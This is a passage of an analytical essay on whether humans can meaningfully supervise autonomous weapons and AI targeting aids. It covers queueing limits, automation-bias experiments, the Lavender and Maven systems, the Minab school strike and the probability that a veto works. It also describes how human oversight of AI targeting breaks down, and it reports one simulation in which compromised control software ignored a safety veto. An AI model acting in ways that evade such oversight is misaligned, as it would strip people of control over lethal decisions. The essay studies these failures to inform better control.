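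Under an approval rule, the unexamined engagements do not go ahead. The queue grows by three every minute, so after five minutes fifteen are waiting, and a new arrival would wait another five minutes. If the weapon is attacking, its user loses opportunities but kills nobody by mistake, but if it is defending a ship, missiles get through. That gives the supervisor a strong reason to approve proposals without examining them, which clears the queue but makes approval a weak form of control.

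Under a veto rule, the unexamined engagements go ahead. Three of the six are then supervised, as level 4 requires, while the machine decides the other three alone, as at level 5, even though the console and the mode are the same for all six. The supervisor can try to pick out the three most doubtful cases, but picking also takes time. The supervisor can instead give each engagement ten seconds, which is half the time it needs.

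Queues also form when there is enough time on average, because engagements do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes the same time to examine, queueing theory gives the average wait before examination starts:

*average wait = utilisation × examination time / (2 × (1 − utilisation))*

With 20-second examinations, the average wait is 10 seconds at 50% utilisation, 20 seconds at 67%, 40 seconds at 80% and 90 seconds at 90%. The 70% figure is a rule of thumb drawn from how people perform, since waits rise smoothly through that point. But they do become long at about the utilisation where the studies found people struggling.

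Attacks are often far more bunched than random arrivals. Suppose eight missiles attack a ship at once, and no others come that month. If the supervisor spends 20 seconds on each, the work takes 160 seconds, so utilisation over the month is practically zero. Yet the supervisor would not get to the eighth missile for 140 seconds, long after it had hit the ship. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots manual skills, estimates that a person helping ten robots would be busy for only 9% to 31% of the time, depending on the skill, but similarly cautions that these averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long they wait.

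### From missiles to drones

In one experiment, 42 U.S. Navy personnel did a task similar to supervising weapons in flight. Using a two-screen simulation, they redirected highly autonomous missiles to time-sensitive targets while doing secondary tasks of varying complexity. They controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles at a time. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance, and their situation awareness suffered. The researchers noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers handling 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11, and concluded that 70% utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting such declines.

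This seems to put the limit between 12 and 16 missiles, but only for matching missiles to targets. Judging whether a target is lawful is a different task, and the limit falls quickly as the task becomes more demanding. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) found that experienced military operators could monitor the technical health of up to 15 drones, but manage the missions and payloads, such as cameras, of only three.

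Better displays can save time without improving judgement. In *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2019) gave 30 volunteers six simulated drones and 170 short reconnaissance and strike tasks. On a strike task, the volunteer looked for a target in a photograph and clicked to fire if it was there or abort if not. With a conventional display, the volunteers completed 95.4% of the tasks and succeeded in 88.4%. A display that drew attention to the most urgent drone raised these figures to 97.3% and 90.4%. Nearly all of the improvement came from completing more tasks, because with either display the volunteers completed about 7% of the tasks, or twelve of the 170, without success. The target was a text box, which is much easier to recognise than a fighter in a crowd.

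Two recent studies looked at how well people keep track of several drones. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, had five military helicopter pilots assign tasks to as many as seven drones in a simulator. The pilots were occasionally told to look at a particular drone on the map, and the researchers timed how long their eyes took to find it. The median was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, and between 0.54 and 0.75 with four to seven, when the times generally varied more. Pilots who had lost track of a drone often looked first at one they had dealt with recently.

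Shillig and colleagues expected pilots to keep track of five to seven objects, but concluded that awareness seemed to get worse with more than two. The evidence for this is thin, since none of the differences was statistically significant. However, the pilots only had to know where their own drones were, which is a small part of situation awareness. A supervisor of weapons also has to know what each target is and who is near it.

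The other study, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when the number of drones changes. Its 34 participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the participant had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy. But when the number jumped by eight or more, people did worse than they did at the same number without a jump. Workload also tended to stay higher than expected after small reductions.

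The task was artificial, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most such monitoring. But a salvo raises the number of engagements suddenly, and a supervisor who can manage eight after building up to them may manage fewer when all eight appear at once. Hunt and colleagues also argue that there is no universal limit, because fan-out varies so much with the task, the controls and the behaviour of the machines.

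### A hundred robots

The largest swarm in this research comes from OFFSET, a programme of the U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied one team's commanders during the programme's final exercise in November 2021, at a mock town where the U.S. Army trains for urban combat. On the main days, the team had 81 to 93 physical drones and ground vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones.

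The commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the town and usually ordered groups of vehicles to do tasks such as surveying a building. Software could choose which vehicles to send, and the vehicles planned their own routes. The team prepared much of each mission in advance, and the commander launched it in stages. In Oregon State University's account of the trials, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

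The commander also had help from colleagues, who changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the software that passed on the orders. Another OFFSET team divided the work further, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). Its "swarm commander" planned the mission, while a separate operator directly commanded the swarm.

To measure overload, Adams and colleagues fitted the commanders with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech, while a meter on the table recorded noise. Every five seconds, software turned the readings into an estimate of overall workload from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload and 25 or less as underload. The measure was rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft.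 Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort.

The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3%, which is roughly half an hour in 17 hours of recordings. On the day important visitors came, the team tried to launch everything at once and keep it moving, and the commander was overloaded in 16% of the estimates during the first 35 minutes. The longest overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds and came the next day, when the communications network was failing and the commander could not get orders through.

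Adams and colleagues conclude that the workload was manageable, while *GURU* stresses that it repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Both are accurate, but the bursts of overload matter more for weapons, because a battle would also concentrate difficult decisions into short periods. Less practised commanders might also have found the work harder, since the two in the study had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years.

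A normal workload also does not show that a commander knows what is happening. At one point the team kept giving orders although the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, which one commander later described as "flying blind."

The trials show even less about judging targets, because printed codes called AprilTags represented everything the robots had to find: non-combatants, hostile fighters, explosive devices and high-value targets. When a robot's camera read a code, the software looked up its meaning and could display the matching icon in the headset, so the commander never had to work out whether someone was a fighter or a civilian. Real fighters do not carry codes, and they may surrender between one look and the next or stand close to people whose deaths would make an attack disproportionate.

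Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system might make more errors and give its commander more work if it had to recognise real objects. The commander could not easily have checked the targets by eye. In earlier exercises, the teams had found live video of little use outdoors because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact.

Suppose each of a hundred robots finds one possible target every ten minutes, and a person needs 20 seconds to examine each one. Ten possible targets then arrive every minute, and examining them takes 200 seconds of work. At 70% utilisation, that would require roughly five people, even if the targets arrived at regular intervals and one commander could direct all the robots.

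### Too little to do

For most of a patrol, the sailor at the automatic gun has too little to do. Hours pass before something needs immediate attention. Cummings and Mitchell note that situation awareness can decline from boredom and complacency as well as from overwork, and that a person may take anything from seconds to minutes to realise that a machine needs help.

Their experiment offers some evidence of this. Unnoticed delays made up the largest share of the total, and a delay counted as unnoticed only if the operator was doing nothing else at the time. In these cases, people sat idle while a drone circled over its target or flew into danger. Boredom is one possible explanation, but the delays were longer in the busier missions, which suggests that the operators had instead lost track of events. A half-hour session with a cash prize for the best performance is also a poorer test of boredom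 than a night watch at sea would be.

After noticing a problem, the supervisor has to remember or work out what the machine was doing, what has changed and what the choices are. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation. They could not measure it, because the computer recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood its problem. Reorientation is part of interaction time, so it lowers fan-out. If it adds 15 seconds to each 15-second interaction in the first example, the limit again falls from five drones to three.

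Adams and colleagues recorded no underload, but their measure may have been unable to detect it. During the last exercise, one commander had nothing to do while he waited for a colleague, and his estimated workload was still about 35, well above the underload threshold of 25.

A machine that can work alone for longer has a higher fan-out, meaning that one person can supervise more of them, but it also gives its supervisor longer idle spells, which can make it harder to stay alert. Commanders could fill the time with other duties, which might help, but the supervisor would then have to drop those duties and reorient when an engagement began. Assigning more machines to each supervisor would also fill the time, but it would worsen the overload when several need attention at once.

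### Control per engagement

From these results, we can estimate how much attention each engagement can get. At 70% utilisation, a supervisor has 42 seconds to divide among the engagements that arrive in a minute. The last column of the table assumes that the supervisor needs five seconds to reorient for each one. That figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured it for weapons.

| Engagements per minute | Attention for each | Left after reorienting |
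|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 2 | 21 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 6 | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 12 | 3.5 seconds | None |

When a supervisor goes from one engagement a minute to six, the attention available for each falls to a sixth, and the time left for thinking falls to less than an eighteenth. The quality of the decisions may fall even faster. If a sound judgement takes 20 seconds, a supervisor with only two seconds may be unable to make one and will probably accept whatever the machine proposes.

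Adding supervisors is the most direct remedy. Porat and colleagues found that teams generally did better than one person handling the same number of vehicles, except when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped. In the last OFFSET exercise, two commanders divided the town. One thought this lowered his workload, while the other felt busier because of the extra talk and the need to coordinate near the boundary.

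One decision can instead cover several engagements, as it did when the swarm commanders directed groups of vehicles. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) takes this further. Its operator types one sentence asking for some houses to be checked for fire, and AI agents plan the flights, search the area and verify what they find. The tests used up to five drones, but the sentence would take no longer to write for fifty. The fan-out is high because the operator no longer makes the individual decisions.

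When a person makes one judgement about a group of engagements, how much control they keep depends on how alike the engagements are. If eight objects are approaching a ship at missile speed from a direction where no aircraft are flying, a sailor can reasonably make one judgement about all of them. Eight vehicles on a road need separate judgements, because one of them may be an ambulance.

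## Do supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

Having enough time for each engagement helps little if the supervisor accepts the machine's advice without checking it. Suppose a ship's computer labels an airliner as a missile and recommends firing, and a sailor agrees without checking the track's height and speed. Psychologists call this an error of commission, because the operator acts on bad advice. If the computer fails to flag a real missile and the sailor overlooks the track while waiting for an alarm, that is an error of omission. Researchers often count both as automation bias, although some call the failure to notice "complacency".

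### Why people stop checking

Supervisors may be less prepared for a mistake when the machine is more reliable. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* People usually have good reason to trust a machine, since a sailor who has seen the computer label 500 tracks correctly seems to have little to gain from checking the next one.

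A supervisor with several duties also tends to neglect the one the machine seems to be handling, which makes errors of omission more likely.

Errors of commission often involve confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan give the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Hundreds of alarms overwhelmed the operators, who concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored some of the information that did not fit. A targeting computer supplies a ready-made explanation, whereas these operators had to come up with their own.

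Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. A veto is an action, so a supervisor whose veto lets a real missile through may be blamed more than one who lets the system carry out a mistaken attack. If supervisors expect to be judged this way, they have a reason not to use the veto.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes an experiment in which participants ran a simulated process-control system and grew used to an aid that worked perfectly. Then, without warning, the aid disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another. Both groups became slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. The experiment probably understates how harmful errors of omission would be at sea, because people can see that an aid has vanished, while a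 radar display looks the same whether it has missed a missile or there is none to detect.

An aid can improve people's overall performance while making them worse at catching its mistakes. *Automation* compared people responding to events with and without a computer aid that was right 88% of the time. People with the aid responded correctly to 88.67% of all events, compared with 83.68% for people without it. But on the six events where the aid was wrong, people with it were right 65% of the time, compared with 97% for people without it. If those six were the aid's only errors, there were 50 events in all, and the aid raised accuracy on the other 44 from about 82% to 92%.

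### The Tomahawk experiment

Cummings and Guerlain tested this kind of advice on a weapons task in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. The U.S. Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and a single strike could involve as many as 128 missiles. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to decide which missile to send. Nobody did this job yet, so Cummings and Guerlain recruited engineering students at the University of Virginia and trained them for about an hour and a half. Six failed a quiz on reading the display, which left 64 participants.

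Each student solved two problems on paper. A printed table listed the missiles and the time left to redirect each one that could reach the new target. For one problem, circles on the table also showed how a computer's formula ranked the three candidate missiles by their suitability for the target. Half of the students with this ranking also had a piece of intelligence that the formula could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

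The ranking made students significantly faster and accounted for about 37% of the variation in decision times that other factors did not explain. It did not significantly change overall accuracy (p = 0.222, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 22% of the time). But students given a wrong recommendation made significantly more mistakes than those given a correct one (p = 0.024). They also decided just as quickly, although the intelligence contradicted the recommendation and should have slowed them down.

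Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the aid seemed to induce a bias, but acknowledged that their test could not establish cause and effect. The extra intelligence may also have made the problem harder, which would have caused some mistakes even without a ranking. Because each student used the ranking only once, the result comes from comparing two groups of about 32 students.

The experiment supports Sharkey's worry that hurried operators will take whatever is at the top of a ranked list, since the wrong ranking seems to have misled some of the students. But the students were matching a missile to a target someone else had already chosen, so they did not have to judge whether the target was lawful.

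### Friend or enemy?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to judge from features such as the shape of its tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with the features partly or wholly hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds.

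In most rounds, respondents gave an answer and then received advice, which was right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Respondents could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index of AI background. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The fall is less certain than the rise, because three-quarters of respondents were in the bottom third of the scale.

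Respondents were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and had better-hidden features. Calling the AI well tested added 1.7 points. The chance of changing an answer fell by about one point for each practice round a respondent had got right.

The curve shows how readily people defer to a machine, but not how often they are wrong to do so. Someone who corrects a wrong answer after good advice counts the same as someone who abandons a right answer after bad advice. The respondents also had good reason to listen to an adviser, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5.

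The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy and compared them with 702 of the earlier respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%.

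Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, AI background and practice scores. Cadets also paid more attention to evidence of reliability, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the AI was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

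This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but the study does not show that their training caused the result. The cadets had chosen a military career, took the survey three years later than the civilians, and were much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52%. The adjustment for practice scores may not remove all of that advantage.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates distrust. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds where the cadet and the AI agreed from the start, so the cadet had no reason to switch.

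The AI's mistakes were also easier to catch than they would be in a real targeting cell, because all participants in these experiments committed to an answer before seeing the advice. A wrong recommendation therefore often contradicted a judgement they had just made. Someone reviewing machine-generated targets normally sees the recommendation first. The experiments also did not test errors of omission, although a supervisor with a veto can permit a wrongful attack by not noticing it.

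### What an approval rate shows

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 10 of the wrong ones and approve everything else. The approval rate is 99%, and the review has reduced the share of wrong targets only from 5% to about 4%.

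The table compares this case with three others, each with 1,000 recommendations.

| Wrong targets recommended | Wrong targets rejected | Sound targets rejected | Approval rate | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 99% | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 95% | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |

A 99% approval rate can mean that reviewers miss four out of five errors, or that they catch every error made by a more accurate machine. A lower rate does not prove that reviewers are careful, since they may be rejecting correct recommendations. Judging the reviewers requires evidence from outside the approval process about which targets were wrong.

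A more accurate machine may be worth having even if people stop checking it. If a system made 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers caught none, they would approve 10 wrong targets instead of 40. This is a strong argument for better machines, but it doesn't show that the reviewers' approval is a form of control.

### Approving targets in Gaza and Iran

Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the American Maven Smart System, which brought this problem to public attention, are decision aids, not autonomous weapons. They recommend targets or help people find them, and people then decide whether to attack. That puts these systems at levels 2 and 3 on Sharkey's scale.

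Press reports in 2024, based on Israeli officers' accounts, said that reviewers had spent about 20 seconds on some of the targets Lavender generated in Gaza. The Israeli military replied that its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, consider the early accounts of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept.

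The two accounts imply different remedies. If reviewers trusted the machine too much, better training might help. But if commanders had decided that a certain level of confidence was enough, a reviewer who approved a target at that level was following the rules. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when people trust a system more than its accuracy warrants because they are following their organisation's procedures, the fault lies with the leadership rather than with individual bias.

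In the war that began on February 28, 2026, U.S. forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Maven combined intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritise targets, and Anthropic's language model Claude provided an additional layer of reasoning. The head of U.S. Central Command said that AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds.

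These figures average one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the whole period. They do not measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people can work in parallel and planners can prepare targets before a war starts. Twenty reviewers sharing 1,000 targets over a 12-hour shift would have about 14 minutes for each. The time saved may also have come from gathering information faster, which could leave people more time to consider it.

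There are still reasons for concern. Steven Feldstein, a former U.S. official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time for reviewing targets was "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure. Staffing may also have changed. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that, before 2026, a U.S. Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. A cut that large leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

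On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor. U.S. officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Media reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to a military record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed.

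Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If both are right, human approval did not prevent the strike, but that alone would not prove automation bias. A reviewer who checks a recommendation against the same outdated record that produced it will find that the two agree, however long the review takes. Extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to check another source, such as a recent image. Ignoring a warning would be a different failure, because the reviewer would already have had contrary evidence.

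Evidence about how AI targeting aids affect civilians overall is scarce. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm from U.S. strikes in Somalia increased when the military introduced early AI targeting aids, and found no evidence that the aids reduced it. The increase may have had other causes, such as changes in the number of strikes or the rules for approving them, but the findings do not support the claim that such aids automatically make attacks more precise.

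### Training, displays and justification

Defenders of decision aids reply that people can learn to use them properly. The West Point results are the best evidence for this. If training explains even part of the gap between cadets and civilians, it could prevent many mistakes. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes from a case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends consistent design as well as training, so that users do not misread an upgraded system.

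Displays can be designed to make no recommendation. After the Tomahawk experiment, Cummings and Guerlain decided that software should find the missiles able to reach a new target but should not rank them. The computer would do the tedious work of checking fuel and warheads, and the operator would choose the missile. They cite a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which accurate advice improved performance, but pilots with wrong advice did worse than pilots with none. The study recommended displays that present information without telling people what to do, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

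It is hard to design a display that gives operators more to examine without also giving them more work. Cummings and colleagues describe a trial of two displays for assigning missiles to missions. Military users generally agreed that the detailed display was too much work, but felt that the simpler graphical one, which gave them more help from software, did not show enough for them to understand the problem fully.

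Explaining the machine's reasoning to supervisors can backfire. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs, according to the review, make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently.

Forced justification requires the reviewer to give a reason before approving a target. The review offers only indirect support for it, and much would depend on the question. A reviewer asked "Why do you approve?" can paste the same standard phrase every time, but one who has to name a source that the machine did not use, and say when someone last checked it, must look for one. In a case like Minab, that question could have exposed an outdated record. Reviewers could also record their own judgement before seeing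 the machine's, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did.

After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Software can compare thousands of records with recent images far faster than people can, so this may be a good way to find outdated entries. But if the checking system relies on the same data as the system that made the recommendation, it will repeat the error, and the reviewer will see that the two systems agree.

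Larry Lewis, a former U.S. government adviser on reducing civilian harm, focuses more on what happens after a strike. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often resulted from assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up the same kind of error. Unless a military investigates the effects of its attacks, it cannot know whether its tools are reducing or increasing civilian harm. Lewis added that militaries don't get features to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

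Most of these checks slow an attack, though investigations afterwards do not. If writing a justification takes 30 seconds, justifying 1,000 targets adds more than eight hours of work. A targeting cell planning strikes on buildings can find that time by adding staff or attacking fewer targets. But for the sailor at the automatic gun, the whole engagement may last less than 30 seconds.

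## What happens when an engagement lasts only seconds?

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, approaching at 700 metres a second, or about twice the speed of sound. The ship has to hit it no closer than 2 kilometres, because debris from a nearer hit could still do damage. The missile covers the 18 kilometres between those points in 25.7 seconds. This is the engagement window, the time between detecting a target and the last moment at which acting against it still works. The ship's computer needs 8 of those seconds to establish a reliable track, and the interceptor needs 2 to reach the missile. The other 15.7 seconds are the decision time, the part of the window left to the human. In general:

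*decision time = (detection distance − last safe distance) / missile speed − tracking time − interceptor's flight time*

If four such missiles arrive together and the sailor deals with them one after another, each gets 3.9 seconds, even if the computer tracks all four at once.

Tracking and flight take the same time however short the window is, so a shorter window reduces only the time left for the human. The table changes one assumption at a time for a single missile.

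| Case | Engagement window | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 25.7 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Radar detects the missile at 10 km | 11.4 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Missile flies at 1,400 metres a second | 12.9 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Radar detects the missile at 40 km | 54.3 seconds | 44.3 seconds |

Halving the detection distance removes more than nine-tenths of the decision time. These numbers are illustrative. A real sailor could start thinking while the computer was still tracking, though with less reliable information. The calculation also doesn't include time to consult the captain.

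### Engagement windows in practice

Missiles that skim the sea stay below the radar's horizon until late in their flight, so a ship may have only 25 to 60 seconds of warning. Ballistic missiles come from above and are visible sooner, but fly faster. During the Houthi attacks on Red Sea shipping, Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer USS Mason said his ship could see them one to two minutes out and he then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. He therefore had between about a thirteenth and a quarter of the warning time to decide. Crews may also have to choose a weapon in those seconds, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*.

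Smith was confident that his crew was ready to engage in that time. According to Task & Purpose, Commander Jeremy Robertson of the USS Carney told reporters that the threat was so fast that he needed complete confidence in his officers, watch teams and systems. Both captains were describing trust they had built before the attack, which a captain with 9 seconds can act on but has little chance to re-examine.

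The time available shrinks further when an outer layer of defence fails. In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's automated gun shot it down. Destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's report in Style Magazine, *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. At 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound, a missile flies eight miles in 43 seconds and one mile in about five.

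Faster missiles leave the gun even less time. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts the range of the Phalanx at a couple of miles and the speed of many supersonic missiles at half a mile to a mile a second. Such a missile would cross that range in two to four seconds.

That was a single missile, and an analyst quoted in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) thought it remained to be seen how crews and systems would handle salvos. The Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun similar to the Phalanx, is designed for salvos. According to NavWeaps' *30mm Goalkeeper*, it can track 30 targets and engage the four most urgent, and can probably deal with two pairs of sea-skimming missiles five seconds apart. A supervisor who had to finish with the first pair before the second arrived would have two and a half seconds per missile.

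Drones usually allow more time. The French company Thales gives about 40 seconds from detection to engagement for its RapidStriker anti-drone system, according to Army Recognition's *French Thales RapidStriker uses 70 mm rockets to defeat drones*. The figure does not separate human time from machine time. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover five kilometres, so a crew that detected it at that distance would have a minute more than the system needs.

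### Reacting and deliberating

Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the U.S. Navy built its close-in weapons for automated responses "that exceed human reaction times". Simple reaction time is rarely the problem, however. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, by Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), 1,469 people pressed a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 0.23 seconds on average, so a sailor could react about 17 times in 3.9 seconds. But the participants knew what would appear and had only one response to make, and they still missed about 3% of the bull's-eyes.

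Taking over from a machine is slower because the person must first work out what is going on. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on partly automated cars, most about drivers who must resume control when the car reaches its limits. Takeover time runs from the car's request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. The review cites an analysis of 520 cases in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers need far longer than the average, which skews the distribution.

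Drivers' average takeover time does not show that an average sailor could take over within 3.9 seconds. The car alerts its driver to take over, but a gun system that has misclassified an airliner as a missile gives no such warning, because it has not detected a problem. Braking quickly also does not show that braking was right. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little time take over quickly but perform poorly, partly because they overreact. A fast response under pressure is therefore weak evidence that the person had enough time.

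Deliberation takes longer still and has no standard duration. In the aircraft-identification experiments by Horowitz and Kahn, people had seven or ten seconds to decide only whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. A supervisor might also have to consider where the shells will fall and who is underneath. Smith's figure of 9 to 15 seconds is the time a captain has, which may be more or less than the time required for a sound judgement.

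In a study by Hermanns and Teubner, cited by Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, time pressure also made people rely more on mental shortcuts when assessing an AI's output. They became worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones, especially on complex tasks or when the AI gave unreliable advice.

### What is a veto worth?

A veto can prevent a mistaken attack only if three things happen. The supervisor must have enough time to check the target, must notice the mistake, and must be able to stop the weapon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the same requirements for human intervention in AI systems generally: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time and a workable means of stopping it. If each is a probability that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, then:

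*chance that a veto prevents the mistake = chance of enough time × chance of noticing × chance of stopping the weapon*

Suppose that half of all checks take less than 8 seconds and one in six takes more than 14.6 seconds (a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 0.6, skewed in the same direction as the drivers' times). Suppose also that a supervisor with enough time notices 60% of mistakes and stops the weapon for 90% of the mistakes they notice. None of these figures comes from measurements of real crews. The table applies them to the 15.7 seconds calculated above, shared equally among missiles that arrive together.

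| Tracks at once | Decision time for each | Chance of enough time | Chance that a veto prevents a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 seconds | 87% | 47% |
| 2 | 7.9 seconds | 49% | 26% |
| 4 | 3.9 seconds | 12% | 6% |
| 8 | 2.0 seconds | 1% | 0.5% |

The gun is at level 4, supervised with a veto, in every row, but the veto is about 90 times less likely to matter in the last row than in the first. This is a serious objection to grading weapons by level alone, since the level describes whether the sailor may intervene, not how likely the intervention is to succeed.

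The real decline could be steeper, because the model keeps the chance of noticing at 60%, while the findings on time pressure suggest that it would fall as well. But a supervisor need not divide the time equally. With four tracks, concentrating on two gives each of those a 49% chance of a completed check and doubles the average across all four from 12% to 24%, but nobody looks at the other two.

The chance of stopping the weapon depends on engineering as well as on speed. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) simulated two drones and a ground vehicle defending a coastal site, each with an automatic safety board that could veto dangerous commands. When the vehicle's own control software was responsible for obeying the veto and that software was compromised, the veto prevented none of the resulting collisions. It prevented all of them when a separate gate blocked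 the commands. The experiment tested a machine's veto, but a human's stop order would fail in the same way if it had to pass through compromised control software.

### The weakest element

A supervisor's chance of success is the product of three probabilities: noticing a mistake, having enough time, and managing to stop the weapon. It can therefore never exceed the smallest of them. With eight tracks at once, the chance of having enough time is 1%, so a supervisor who was perfect at the other two would still succeed only 1% of the time, an improvement of half a percentage point. With one track, the same perfection would raise the chance of success from 47% to 87%.

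A score that adds the elements together can hide this. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, rate human control over cyber weapons on five dimensions, each from 0 to 1, and weight them as follows:

*control = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit*

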